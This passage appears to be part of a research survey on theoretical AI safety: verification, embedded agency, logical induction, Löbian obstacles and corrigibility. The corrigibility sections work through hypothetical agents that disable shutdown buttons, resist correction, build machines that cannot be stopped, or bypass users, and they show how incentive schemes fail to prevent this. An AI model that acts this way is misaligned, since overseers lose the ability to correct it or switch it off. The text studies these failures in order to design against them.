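- The **world model** *m* takes a state and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next.
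- The **specification** ψ gives each combination of policy and world model a value from 0 to 1.
- The **verifier** *V* calculates ψ(π, *m*), or a range of values that contains it.

The system qualifies if the verifier's result falls within a range people have agreed to accept. Ideally, the public would help decide how much risk that range allows. The world model must also cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and should overestimate dangers where it cannot be exact.

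In the nursery, ψ could be the highest probability, under any weather the model allows, that the room ever exceeds 23 degrees. If nobody knows how likely sunshine is, no single probability can represent the weather (this is called Knightian uncertainty), so the world model includes every possible mixture of sun and cloud. Then ψ is 1 for the original controller, because some sequences of weather are certain to break the limit, and 0 for the repaired one. If the model instead treats the weather as a coin toss, ψ for the original controller is 5/16 over a single warm-up.

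The definition does not require anyone to understand how the AI works internally. If the verifier can check each output before it takes effect, the AI that produced it can remain a black box. The guarantee can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate that approaches the right answer as the verifier runs longer.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library used by about a million developers, criticised this framework in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification but thinks the framework has not solved the safety problem, "just moved it around a bit". In Hatfield-Dodds's view, developers would still have to convince everyone that the world model matches the world, and could instead spend that time asking directly what might go wrong.

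Nora Ammann, one of the paper's authors, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that writing them in a model lets other people challenge them. The model can also be imprecise without being wrong. For example, a model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be enough to prove what the designer needs.

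Hatfield-Dodds objected that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to show that the method is feasible, but powerful AI in general to show that it is important. This is a fair criticism of the general argument. Ammann accepts that the approach does not suit chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for something as open as natural language, and recommends it for jobs such as managing power grids and supply chains. The case for guarantees is strong for those jobs. For a general-purpose assistant, Dalrymple and colleagues have shown that tests are inadequate but have not shown that a better method is available.

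### How theories and verification methods depend on each other

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds both kinds of tool in its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed before Ammann took over. One group of researchers is developing a common mathematical language for systems that combine software, physical processes and neural networks. Others are building software that AI agents will use to write proofs in that language and people will use to review the specifications and assumptions.

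Rapid progress in AI changed ARIA's plans as well as MIRI's. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ARIA had cancelled a project to develop specialised AI for this work because general models would probably soon be able to do it. According to Ammann, ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools. MIRI had concluded that theorists would run out of time, but ARIA expected AI to do much of the proving for them.

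An AI can take over the search for a proof because a proof checker will reject its mistakes. But someone still has to define what it should prove, and that can require a theory. Suppose a designer wants to prove that the nursery controller never harms the baby. The specification "never above 23 degrees" fails if the day begins at 30 degrees in a heatwave, even though the controller rightly keeps the heater off. To write a specification that covers only what the controller causes, the designer needs a definition of harm, which depends on a theory of causation.

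Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a definition that uses causal models, which describe how variables depend on each other and what would change if someone altered one of them. Each outcome has a utility *U* between 0 and 1, and each situation has a default utility *d*, which represents what is normal. An action that leads to outcome *o* causes harm if

*U*(*o*) < *d*, and some other action would have led to an outcome *o*′ with *U*(*o*′) > *U*(*o*).

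Suppose a room scores 1 if it is between 18 and 23 degrees and 0 otherwise, with a default of 1. If the room is at 22 degrees in sunshine and the controller leaves the heater on, the temperature rises to 24, which scores 0. Switching the heater off would have brought the room to 21, which scores 1, so the controller has caused harm. In the heatwave, the room cools from 30 degrees to 29 with the heater off, which scores 0. It would also have scored 0 with the heater on, so the controller has done no harm. A verifier can make this comparison for every temperature, and the repaired controller passes from any whole-degree starting temperature.

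Verification can also expose faults in the theory. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that the full definition of causation is more complicated than this one, and adding a second heater shows why. Suppose each heater has its own controller and could overheat the room by itself. If both controllers leave their heaters on, neither has caused harm by the simple definition, because the other heater would have overheated the room anyway. A verifier that checks the controllers one at a time will therefore approve both while the baby overheats. One solution is to treat the two commands as a single action. The controllers then caused the harm together, because the room would have stayed comfortable with both heaters off. But the verifier now has to check combinations of commands, and the number of combinations doubles with every added heater.

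## Open problems about how an ideal agent should reason

Most theories of rational choice treat an agent as separate from its world, like a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, and nothing in the game can alter the player's brain. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts this player with a robot that is part of the world it is trying to change. The robot is smaller than that world, so it cannot hold a complete model of it. It is made of ordinary parts, which it can rebuild or break, and its own choices are among the events it has to predict.

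Soares and Fallenstein asked how an ideal agent should learn, what its goals should refer to, how it should make decisions, how it should handle mathematical facts it has not had time to work out, and when it should trust a smarter successor. They treated shutdown and the learning of human values as separate problems.

### Naturalised induction

Induction means predicting from past observations, and Ray Solomonoff described an ideal version of it in 1964. His predictor receives bits one at a time and gives a probability for the next one. Like the computer with unlimited power in the previous section, it treats every possible program as a hypothesis and discards those that conflict with its observations. It then takes a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions. A program ℓ bits long has a starting weight of 1/2^ℓ, so shorter programs count more.

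Suppose the bits so far are 01010101. A program that alternates forever is 10 bits long, and a program that alternates for eight bits and then prints only 1s is 18 bits long. The shorter program has 2⁸ = 256 times the weight, so considering only these two programs, the odds are 256 to 1 that the next bit is 0.

This method limits how much worse the predictor can do than any program it gives weight to. If the predictor's loss on each bit is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that appeared, its total loss can exceed that of a program with a starting weight of 1/2¹⁰ by at most 10, however long the string gets.

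Marcus Hutter later added actions. In Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, each program predicts the observations and rewards that would follow from what the agent does. Roughly, AIXI gives a plan the score

Σ (1/2^ℓ(*q*)) · *R*(*q*, plan)

where the sum runs over every program *q* that fits the history, ℓ(*q*) is the program's length and *R* is the total reward it predicts. AIXI takes the first action of the best plan. (In the full definition, later actions can also depend on what the agent sees in the meantime.)

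AIXI is like the video-game player because its hypotheses don't include a world with AIXI in it. Its hypotheses are all programs, and no program can compute AIXI's choices. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes how, when two such agents interact, neither one's hypotheses include the truth, because each agent is part of the other's environment. Making the agents computable does not solve the problem. If two players of rock-paper-scissors try to predict each other by simulation, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes.

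The guarantee about prediction holds even when every hypothesis is false, but the agent's probabilities may then swing back and forth forever. The known theorems about how well AIXI acts assume that one of its hypotheses is true. AIXI also treats its own decision rule as fixed. It can learn that touching a certain wire leads to low rewards, but not that the wire could change the circuits that make its choices.

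Naturalised induction is the problem of finding a theory like Solomonoff's for an agent inside its environment. The theory would have to specify which possible worlds contain a given agent, which of those worlds count as simpler, and how to score the agent.

The best partial answer uses an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program will ever stop. An ordinary oracle cannot answer such questions about programs that consult it, because a program could query the oracle about its own next action and then do the opposite. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) defined a reflective oracle, which answers at random whenever a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. An AIXI-like agent with a reflective oracle can consider worlds that contain other agents of the same kind. In rock-paper-scissors, two of these agents can each play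 every move a third of the time and hold correct beliefs about each other.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated, partly because a program can approximate one such oracle more and more closely. But the agent still needs unlimited computing power.

Wyeth and Hutter also analysed a more direct repair, in which the agent predicts its own actions by the same rules as everything else. They considered a world that repeats the agent's last action back to it. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule easily, but they proved that some sequences of actions prevent the modified agent from ever learning it reliably. A standard correction, which rescales the agent's probabilities so that they add up to 1, fixes this in every world without randomness. It is not known whether the correction also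 works in worlds with randomness. It is also not known whether the uncorrected agent would ever choose those sequences itself, because the proof lets an adversary choose the actions.

### Ontology identification

AIXI's goal is easy to state because its rewards arrive from outside as numbers, but this also gives it a reason to seize control of whatever delivers them. Soares and Fallenstein expected penalties for tampering to make the problem worse, because a clever agent would behave well only until nobody could stop it.

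The diamond-making program that MIRI imagined instead has a goal in the world, which is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond here means carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The program runs on a computer the size of Jupiter and controls laboratories and robotic factories.

The program has to model the world, predict the result of each plan and count the diamond in each predicted future. The counting is hard because Solomonoff's hypotheses are programs that output observations, with no labels to show which parts of them represent diamond. An agent that uses them can predict what its cameras will show, but not how much diamond there will be.

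Suppose the programmers write the first model by hand, as a list of atoms and a list of bonds. The program can then count the entries labelled "carbon" that are bonded to four others with that label. Later it studies physics and adopts a better model, which lists protons, neutrons and electrons. Nothing in the new model is labelled "carbon", so every plan scores zero and the program has no reason to prefer one to another. This is an ontological crisis (an ontology is the set of kinds of things that a model contains).

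A programmer could redefine carbon as any nucleus with six protons, but the new model raises new questions. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but a few have eight and are radioactive, so the programmer has to decide whether a radioactive diamond counts. In quantum mechanics, a bond is a pattern in where the electrons are likely to be, and it comes in degrees, so the programmer also has to decide how much bonding is enough. The next advance in physics would require another patch, perhaps after the program had stopped accepting patches.

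People cope with such changes fairly well. Someone who learns that a diamond ring is really a disturbance in quantum fields still wants to keep the ring. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this is because people value things like rings and other people, which exist only in high-level models, so a new theory of the lowest level doesn't change their values. MIRI wanted an algorithm that builds models with several levels and keeps a goal attached to the right level as the others change, but it did not know how to write one, even for the Jupiter-sized computer. MIRI's *Aligning advanced AI with human interests* lists a solution to ontological crises for a limited class of models and a suggestion for extending it.

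The same problem arises in practice with trained neural networks, because nobody labels their internal concepts. To give a network the goal of making diamonds, rather than appearing to make them, engineers would have to find its concept of diamond and ensure that further training did not change it.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can choose by imagining each available action, predicting the consequences and taking the best one. But a program that can reason about its own source code may be able to prove which action it will take, and it is then unclear what imagining the other actions means. Conditional probability does not help, because the probability of *B* given *A* is P(*A* and *B*)/P(*A*), which is 0/0 if *A* is an action the agent is certain not to take.

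Demski and Garrabrant show how badly this can go. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it cares only about money. Let *A* be the note it takes and *U* the money it gets. The agent knows the rules of the game and its own program, which is as follows:

1. Spend a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if *A* = 5 then *U* = *x*, and if *A* = 10 then *U* = *y*", where *x* and *y* can be 0, 5 or 10.
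2. If a proof turns up with *x* greater than *y*, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

If the agent searches for a proof for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though it gives up the $10 only if it has a proof that the $5 is better.

The explanation is Löb's theorem, published in 1955. Write □*P* for "*P* is provable" in some formal system that can express ordinary arithmetic. According to the theorem, if the system proves "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", then it also proves *P* itself:

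□(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*

Now let *P* be the statement "if *A* = 5 then *U* = 5, and if *A* = 10 then *U* = 0".

1. Suppose *P* is provable. The agent finds the proof, sees that 5 is more than 0 and takes the $5.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of *P* is true.
3. It does not take the $10. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever comes after it, so the second half of *P* is true as well.
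4. Therefore, if *P* is provable, *P* is true. The agent can prove this much by studying its own program.
5. By Löb's theorem, *P* is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent has made no logical mistake. "If I take the $10, I get nothing" is true, but only because it does not take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. (A search with a time limit requires a version of Löb's theorem for proofs up to a given length, which is among the results that MIRI lists.)

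A programmer could have the agent try short proofs first and act on the results. In this game it would take the $10, because the genuine proof is very short. In a game that is harder to predict, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly changes, so the agent could again act on the spurious one.

Making the agent less certain of its own behaviour does not reliably solve the problem either. Suppose an agent knows that it always turns left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. It predicts that turning right would go badly, because it would turn right only if it were damaged, and a damaged agent does everything badly. So it keeps turning left and never learns what is on the right.

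Occasional random actions work better, provided the agent cannot predict them, because it will eventually take the $10 and discover that doing so is worth $10. But the agent can also learn the wrong lesson from random actions. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read its source code. One random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer could not have foreseen it, so the agent could wrongly learn that stealing pays, even though a policy of stealing would lose it the job.

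Similar trouble arises when an agent meets a copy of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. An agent will defect if it treats its copy's choice as fixed while considering its own. Yet the two always choose alike, so either both cooperate or both defect. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that handles this correctly, even if the copy is written in a different programming language or makes the same choice only 98 per cent of the time.

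Suppose a program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and defects otherwise. When it plays a copy of itself, let *P* be "both cooperate". If *P* is provable, each copy finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so *P* is true. By Löb's theorem, *P* is therefore provable, and both copies cooperate. If the proof system is sound, the program never cooperates with an opponent that defects. Bárász and colleagues built working programs of this general kind in 2014.

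Wei Dai's updateless decision theory is a more general proposal, in which an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to in advance. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses the agent $10. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, so an updateless agent pays. The theory assumes that the agent's earlier self could foresee every situation, which an agent much smaller than its world cannot do.

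Demski and Garrabrant take the $5 puzzle to show that people cannot say exactly what considering an action involves, even when everything about the situation is known. They do not expect real machines to get stuck with the $5. They also point out that the right answer is easy to see from outside the problem. This is reassuring for verification, because an engineer checking whether a heater controller causes harm can put each command into the model and compare the results. The difficulty returns if the model has to include copies of the controller or other systems that predict it.

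### Logical uncertainty

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things people already know. They can resolve it by thinking, unlike the uncertainty about coins that probability theory covers, which they resolve by looking. For example, in 2014 Yitang Zhang published a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. This seemed to support the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2, but it is hard to say how much more confident it should have made mathematicians.

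Ordinary probability theory does not allow an ideal reasoner to be uncertain about mathematical truths. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Like every mathematical truth, this follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2. A statement is always at least as probable as anything that implies it, so an ideal reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows how to relax this requirement. It describes a reasoner that posts daily prices for shares in mathematical statements. A share pays $1 if its statement is true, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75 per cent. A slow deductive process adds proved theorems to a public list. Traders, which are computer programs, use the prices to decide what to buy and sell.

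On day *n*, a trader's total holdings have a value *W*(*T*₁ + … + *T*ₙ) for each assignment *W* of "true" and "false" to the statements that is consistent with the list *D*ₙ so far. Here *T*ᵢ is the trader's trade on day *i*, including the cash it paid or received. The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and all consistent assignments, have a lower limit but no upper limit, which means it can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. The logical induction criterion is that no trader whose running time grows polynomially (no faster than some fixed power of *n*) exploits the market.

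For example, suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 10.

| Day | Total paid | Lowest possible value of shares | Lowest possible net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | $4.50 | $0 | −$4.50 |
| 10 | $5 | $10 | $5 |
| 100 | $50 | $100 | $50 |

The trader never risks more than $4.50, and its profits grow forever. To satisfy the criterion, the reasoner has to let the price rise towards $1.

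A trader can also profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose the list shows that at least one of two statements is true, and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents. Buying one of each costs 50 cents and guarantees at least $1, even if nobody ever proves either statement. Each trader can therefore enforce a single pattern, such as "these prices should add up to at least $1", without understanding anything else.

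Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for any deductive process, some computer program produces prices that meet the criterion. Their algorithm adds new traders every day, limits each one's losses and combines them into a single large trader. It then sets prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing.

Such prices exist only because the rules forbid sudden changes of strategy. The statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents" shows why. Everyone should buy it at 49 cents, when it is true, and sell it at 50, when it is false. If traders could switch abruptly at 50 cents, no price would be stable. But their orders have to change smoothly with the price, so there is always a price in between at which they neither buy nor sell.

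If a reasoner meets the criterion, its probabilities converge, and in the limit they obey the laws of probability. If a fast program can generate a list of theorems, the reasoner learns to give them high probabilities as they come up, often long before it could prove them. If the digits of π are hard to predict, its probability that a distant digit is a 7 approaches 10 per cent. It also learns to predict its own probabilities accurately.

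The algorithm is nevertheless useless in practice, and was never meant to be run. It wastes an enormous amount of computation, and nobody can direct it to a particular question. Worse, no program can calculate how long to wait for good answers. If one could, people could decide whether any given statement is provable by waiting that long and checking whether its price had risen close enough to $1, and no program can decide provability for every statement.

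The theorem also leaves the five-and-ten problem unsolved. Once the agent has proved that it will not take the $10, the probability of taking it goes to zero, and the agent's beliefs about what would follow if it did take the $10 are not guaranteed to be reasonable. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a further problem for updateless agents. Such an agent relies on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. The paper sketches some extra conditions that might help, but does not yet prove that they are enough.

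### Vingean reflection

An AI that designs a more intelligent AI cannot check every decision its successor will make, because if it could, the successor would not be more intelligent. It has to rely instead on a general fact about the successor, such as that it acts only when it has proved an action safe. Researchers call reasoning about a smarter agent Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard such agents are to predict. Soares and Fallenstein thought existing verification methods could show that a military drone follows its rules of engagement, but saw checking an AI commander that runs a whole war as a very different problem.

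This kind of trust conflicts with Löb's theorem. Suppose a parent and its successor both use the formal system *T*, and each acts only after proving in *T* that the action is safe.

1. The parent knows that the successor will take an action only if *T* proves "this action is safe".
2. To approve the successor, the parent has to conclude that the action really is safe.
3. It therefore needs to prove, in *T*, "if *T* proves that this action is safe, then it is safe".
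4. By Löb's theorem, *T* proves this only for actions that *T* already proves safe.
5. The parent would have to prove each possible action safe in advance, which is the work it wanted to leave to the successor.

Adding the missing trust to *T* as an axiom would make *T* inconsistent. If *T* contained "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true" for every statement *P*, including "0 = 1", then by Löb's theorem *T* would prove that 0 = 1. This difficulty is known as the Löbian obstacle.

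The proof of Löb's theorem shows the source of the problem. Suppose a system proves "if *P* is provable, then *P*". Let *L* be the sentence "if *L* is provable, then *P*". If *L* is provable, the system can also prove that *L* is provable, and from these it can prove *P*. By the assumption, *P* is then true. This argument proves "if *L* is provable, then *P*", which is *L* itself. So *L* is provable, and *P* follows.

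The proof requires a system that can combine its conclusions, recognise its own proofs and form sentences that refer to themselves. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which economists and computer scientists use to model agents, become inconsistent once they allow such sentences. It also offers two new logics that avoid the obstacle.

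Another way around the problem is to give each successor a weaker system. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), summarizing work by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, explains that *T* cannot prove its own proofs trustworthy, but it can prove this of a weaker system. A designer could start with a strong system and plan for a thousand generations, each able to prove a little less than its parent. This would meet part of Yampolskiy and Fox's challenge of staying safe through thousands of upgrades. However, it is odd for machines to lose reasoning power as they improve, and the designer has to choose the number of generations at the start.

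*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests having the successor only search for proofs, while the parent decides what to do with them. The parent then no longer has to approve all the successor's future judgements in advance. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean preventing it from changing some of its code.

Trusting the successor without a reason does not work. In the procrastination paradox, an agent has to press a button at some point, and any day will do. Each morning it reasons that tomorrow's version of itself will make sure the button gets pressed, so it can safely wait. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

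Using probabilities may be a better way around the problem. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, although Soares and Fallenstein noted that many related obstacles also affected early probabilistic logics. Demski and colleagues have since proved some results for updateless agents that maximise expected utility. They ask when an agent's properties "tile", meaning that the agent does not want to change them in its later selves.

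Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. If only outward behaviour affects the results, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it can choose the same behaviour from the start and get the same results. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later self.

An agent that makes one decision at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or a green button and erases its memory in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to choose red on the other occasion, it chooses red on this one too, although choosing green both times would earn it more.

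Demski and colleagues proved that this agent will not prefer to modify itself either, but they had to assume that such failures do not happen. They also assumed that each modification changes only one future decision, and that the agent can estimate how good its later choice will be without knowing what it will choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. This is close to assuming that the agent can predict its successor, which the theory was supposed to avoid. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated set of notes, allows the estimate to be off by a small amount. Self-modification can then look better by at most that amount, so the agent's trust becomes complete only if its errors shrink to zero as it learns.

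### The distance from trained models

Nobody appears to have applied any of these theorems to a trained model. Demski and colleagues say that results like theirs have "a long way to go" before they can give significant practical advice. Part of the reason is that the theorems assume an agent with a known decision rule, and often an explicit utility function or proof system. Engineers do not know how to extract these from a neural network's weights.

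Some of the ideas could be useful without the theorems. Logical induction suggests an easy test for a language model, which is to check whether the probabilities it gives for a mathematical statement and its negation add up to 1. A model that fails would lose money to a very simple trader, though one that passes might still be wrong about both. Letting a successor think but not act also has a practical counterpart, since proof checkers already let engineers use proofs from systems they do not trust.

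## Corrigibility: agents that accept correction and shutdown

An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown without resisting or provoking them. An engineer can switch off a faulty heater and repair it, but this may not work for an AI that plans to achieve a goal. The AI usually cannot achieve its goal once it is switched off, so if it can foresee this, it has a reason to disable the switch.

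Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied an agent that maximises expected utility and has a shutdown button. They looked for a utility function that meets five conditions:

- The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It has no reason to prevent this.
- It has no reason to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
- It builds other agents, or new versions of itself, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
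- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

"Corrigibility" uses the shutdown button as a small model of correction in general, not as a device anyone was expected to install. The paper also rejects penalties for deception, because the agent would still have a reason to look for kinds of deception that the penalties did not cover. It compares adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

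### Paying the agent to shut down

Suppose an agent gets utility 10 if it keeps running and 0 if it shuts down. There is an even chance that someone will press its shutdown button, and disabling the button reduces the agent's utility by 1. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected utility is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. If it disables the button, its utility is 10 − 1 = 9, so an agent that maximizes expected utility disables the button.

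The designer can give the agent extra utility whenever someone presses the button. The table shows what happens with different amounts if pressing the button itself lowers the agent's utility by 1.

| Payment | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | **9** | −1 |
| 10 | **10** | 9 | 9 |
| 14 | 12 | 9 | **13** |

Any compensation between 8 and 12 works here. If tampering reduces the agent's utility by only 0.1, the compensation must be between 9.8 and 10.2. Too much compensation can be as dangerous as none, because an agent that cannot reach its button may do something harmful so that people will press it.

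A fixed payment stops working when the agent's prospects change. If it finds a way to make running worth 20, a payment of 10 no longer makes up for shutdown, and it disables the button after all. Stuart Armstrong's method, utility indifference, recalculates the payment for each action *a*:

payment(*a*) = E[*U*_N | no press, *a*] − E[*U*_S | press, *a*]

Here *U*_N is the utility function for normal operation and *U*_S is one that rewards shutting down properly. The agent then expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent shuts down when someone presses the button and will not give up any utility just to change the chance of a press. Before a press, it behaves exactly as if it believed that one would never happen.

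That last property can lead the agent to build machines that nobody can stop. Suppose it is writing software for construction machines, and making them obey shutdown commands would lower its utility by 0.1. The designer has set *U*_S to −1,000 if the machines keep going after a press. If the agent skips the work, it gets 10 when nobody presses the button. When someone does, it gets −1,000 plus a compensating term of 1,010, which is also 10. If it does the work, it gets 9.9 either way. It therefore skips the work, and no penalty is large enough to change that choice, because the compensating term grows to cancel it. For the same reason, the agent would not give up 0.1 to repair its own button.

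The agent also has a reason to press the button after bad news. Suppose it gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the expected utility given no press would be 10. The payment makes a press worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm.

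Soares and colleagues thought they might fix the coin problem by having the agent consider what would have happened if the button had not been pressed, instead of averaging over the cases where it was not. The five-and-ten problem shows how hard it is to define such counterfactuals for an agent that can reason about itself. Soares and colleagues considered the construction machines a harder problem, because the compensation itself causes it.

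The more recent *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes scoring each action by the reward the agent would predict if it could block all correction without penalty. The agent then gains nothing by disabling the shutdown button, because the score already assumes that nobody will interfere. The agent must also pursue this score myopically, without accepting a lower score now for a higher one later. According to Hudson, this makes nearly any goal corrigible without loss of performance and discourages deliberate self-modification. Hudson tested the proposal in small simulated grid worlds and by describing such goals to language models in their prompts.

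Elliott Thornley proved a more general result in 2024, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes. An agent that prefers what it expects with the button unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one with the opposite preference will try to cause a press. Thornley assumed, among other things, that the agent cares only about results and not about whether it tampered with the button. As a solution, he proposes an agent with no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time. Thorstad suggests another possibility, using the example of a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but prefers to drop it once its owner tells it to. This is a good model of obedience, but a dog with those preferences might also learn to eat where its owner cannot see.

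### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives an agent an incentive to preserve people's ability to stop it. The robot in the game tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to approve it or switch the robot off.

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the paper, illustrates this with a robot called Rob that could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob's estimate of the booking's value to her ranges from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice approves, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Asking is worth 8 more because Alice can reject a booking she would dislike.

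In general, if *U* is the action's value to the person, asking is better than the best alternative by

Δ = min{P(*U* > 0) · E[*U* | *U* > 0], P(*U* < 0) · E[−*U* | *U* < 0]}

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The proof assumes that the person approves an action exactly when it is good for them. The robot would learn nothing about what anyone wants from being switched off by lightning, so it would have no reason to leave itself exposed to it.

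The robot has less reason to ask as it becomes more confident. Suppose Rob now thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking first is worth 40.5. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that Rob might mishear the answer. If Rob gets one answer in ten the wrong way round, asking is worth only 36.4, so it books without asking. With these numbers, Rob books without asking whenever the error rate is above about 1.2 per cent.

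Alice's own mistakes have the same effect. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a designer cannot simply make the robot very unsure about everything because, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes, it would then defer so readily that it would be too inefficient to be useful.

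Neth also questions whether an AI would always want more information. In 1967, I. J. Good proved that free information never hurts an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse information because it might be misleading. Exact updating is also too slow for large problems, and an agent that knows it might update wrongly will sometimes do better without the information.

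Even a perfectly rational person may know less than the AI. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern, and only the user knows which operating system version is running. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

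| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average is 1.75, so the best assistant sometimes bypasses the user. If it could tell the user which code it had, asking would be worth 2, and the best assistant would no longer bypass the user. But Garber and colleagues proved that giving the user more information, or allowing limited communication, can make the best assistant defer less often.

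Soares and colleagues had a more basic objection to relying on uncertainty, which is that it gives an agent a reason to accept correction only about the things it is uncertain of. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction, expecting to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would want to find out. But it would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because it has no doubt that satisfaction is the goal.

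### Deference as the first priority

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) rewards deference directly, so the agent does not need to be uncertain in order to defer. The agent's utility function has five parts, with weights far enough apart that a later part can never outweigh an earlier one in the choices that matter. The example weights in this table meet Nayebi's conditions when the task is worth at most 10 and side effects score either 0 or −1.

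| Part | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting or shutting down without it | 300 |
| Access to the switch | 0 if the switch is as likely to work as before, negative otherwise | 130 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 120 |
| Caution | 0 for no side effects, −1 otherwise | 100 |
| Task | −10 to 10 | 1 |

Acting without approval lowers the agent's deference score by 600, from 300 to −300. The most it could gain from the other parts is 360 (240 for truthfulness, 100 for caution and 20 for the task), so it always waits for approval.

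Nayebi's single-round theorem states that every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, avoids side effects and then does the task as well as it can. This holds even when the person and the AI have different information. In the file-deletion example, the assistant could truthfully say that it has legacy code and then wait.

The agent waits because waiting earns the most points, and the model assumes that the switch works whenever the agent waits. The theorem still shows that the five parts can coexist. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) reaches a similar structure, in which shutdown takes strict priority over usefulness.

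Nayebi also proves that a corrigible agent need not do any good. If an action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1 and the person approves everything, the agent obeys and does harm every time. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi has to assume that the person refuses whenever refusing is better and that shutting down is not harmful in itself.

A real system would have to learn the five parts from data and would make mistakes. The theorem for this case gives an upper limit on the probability that the agent acts or shuts down without approval, lies or causes side effects:

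P(failure) ≤ (ε_plan + 4ε_model) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

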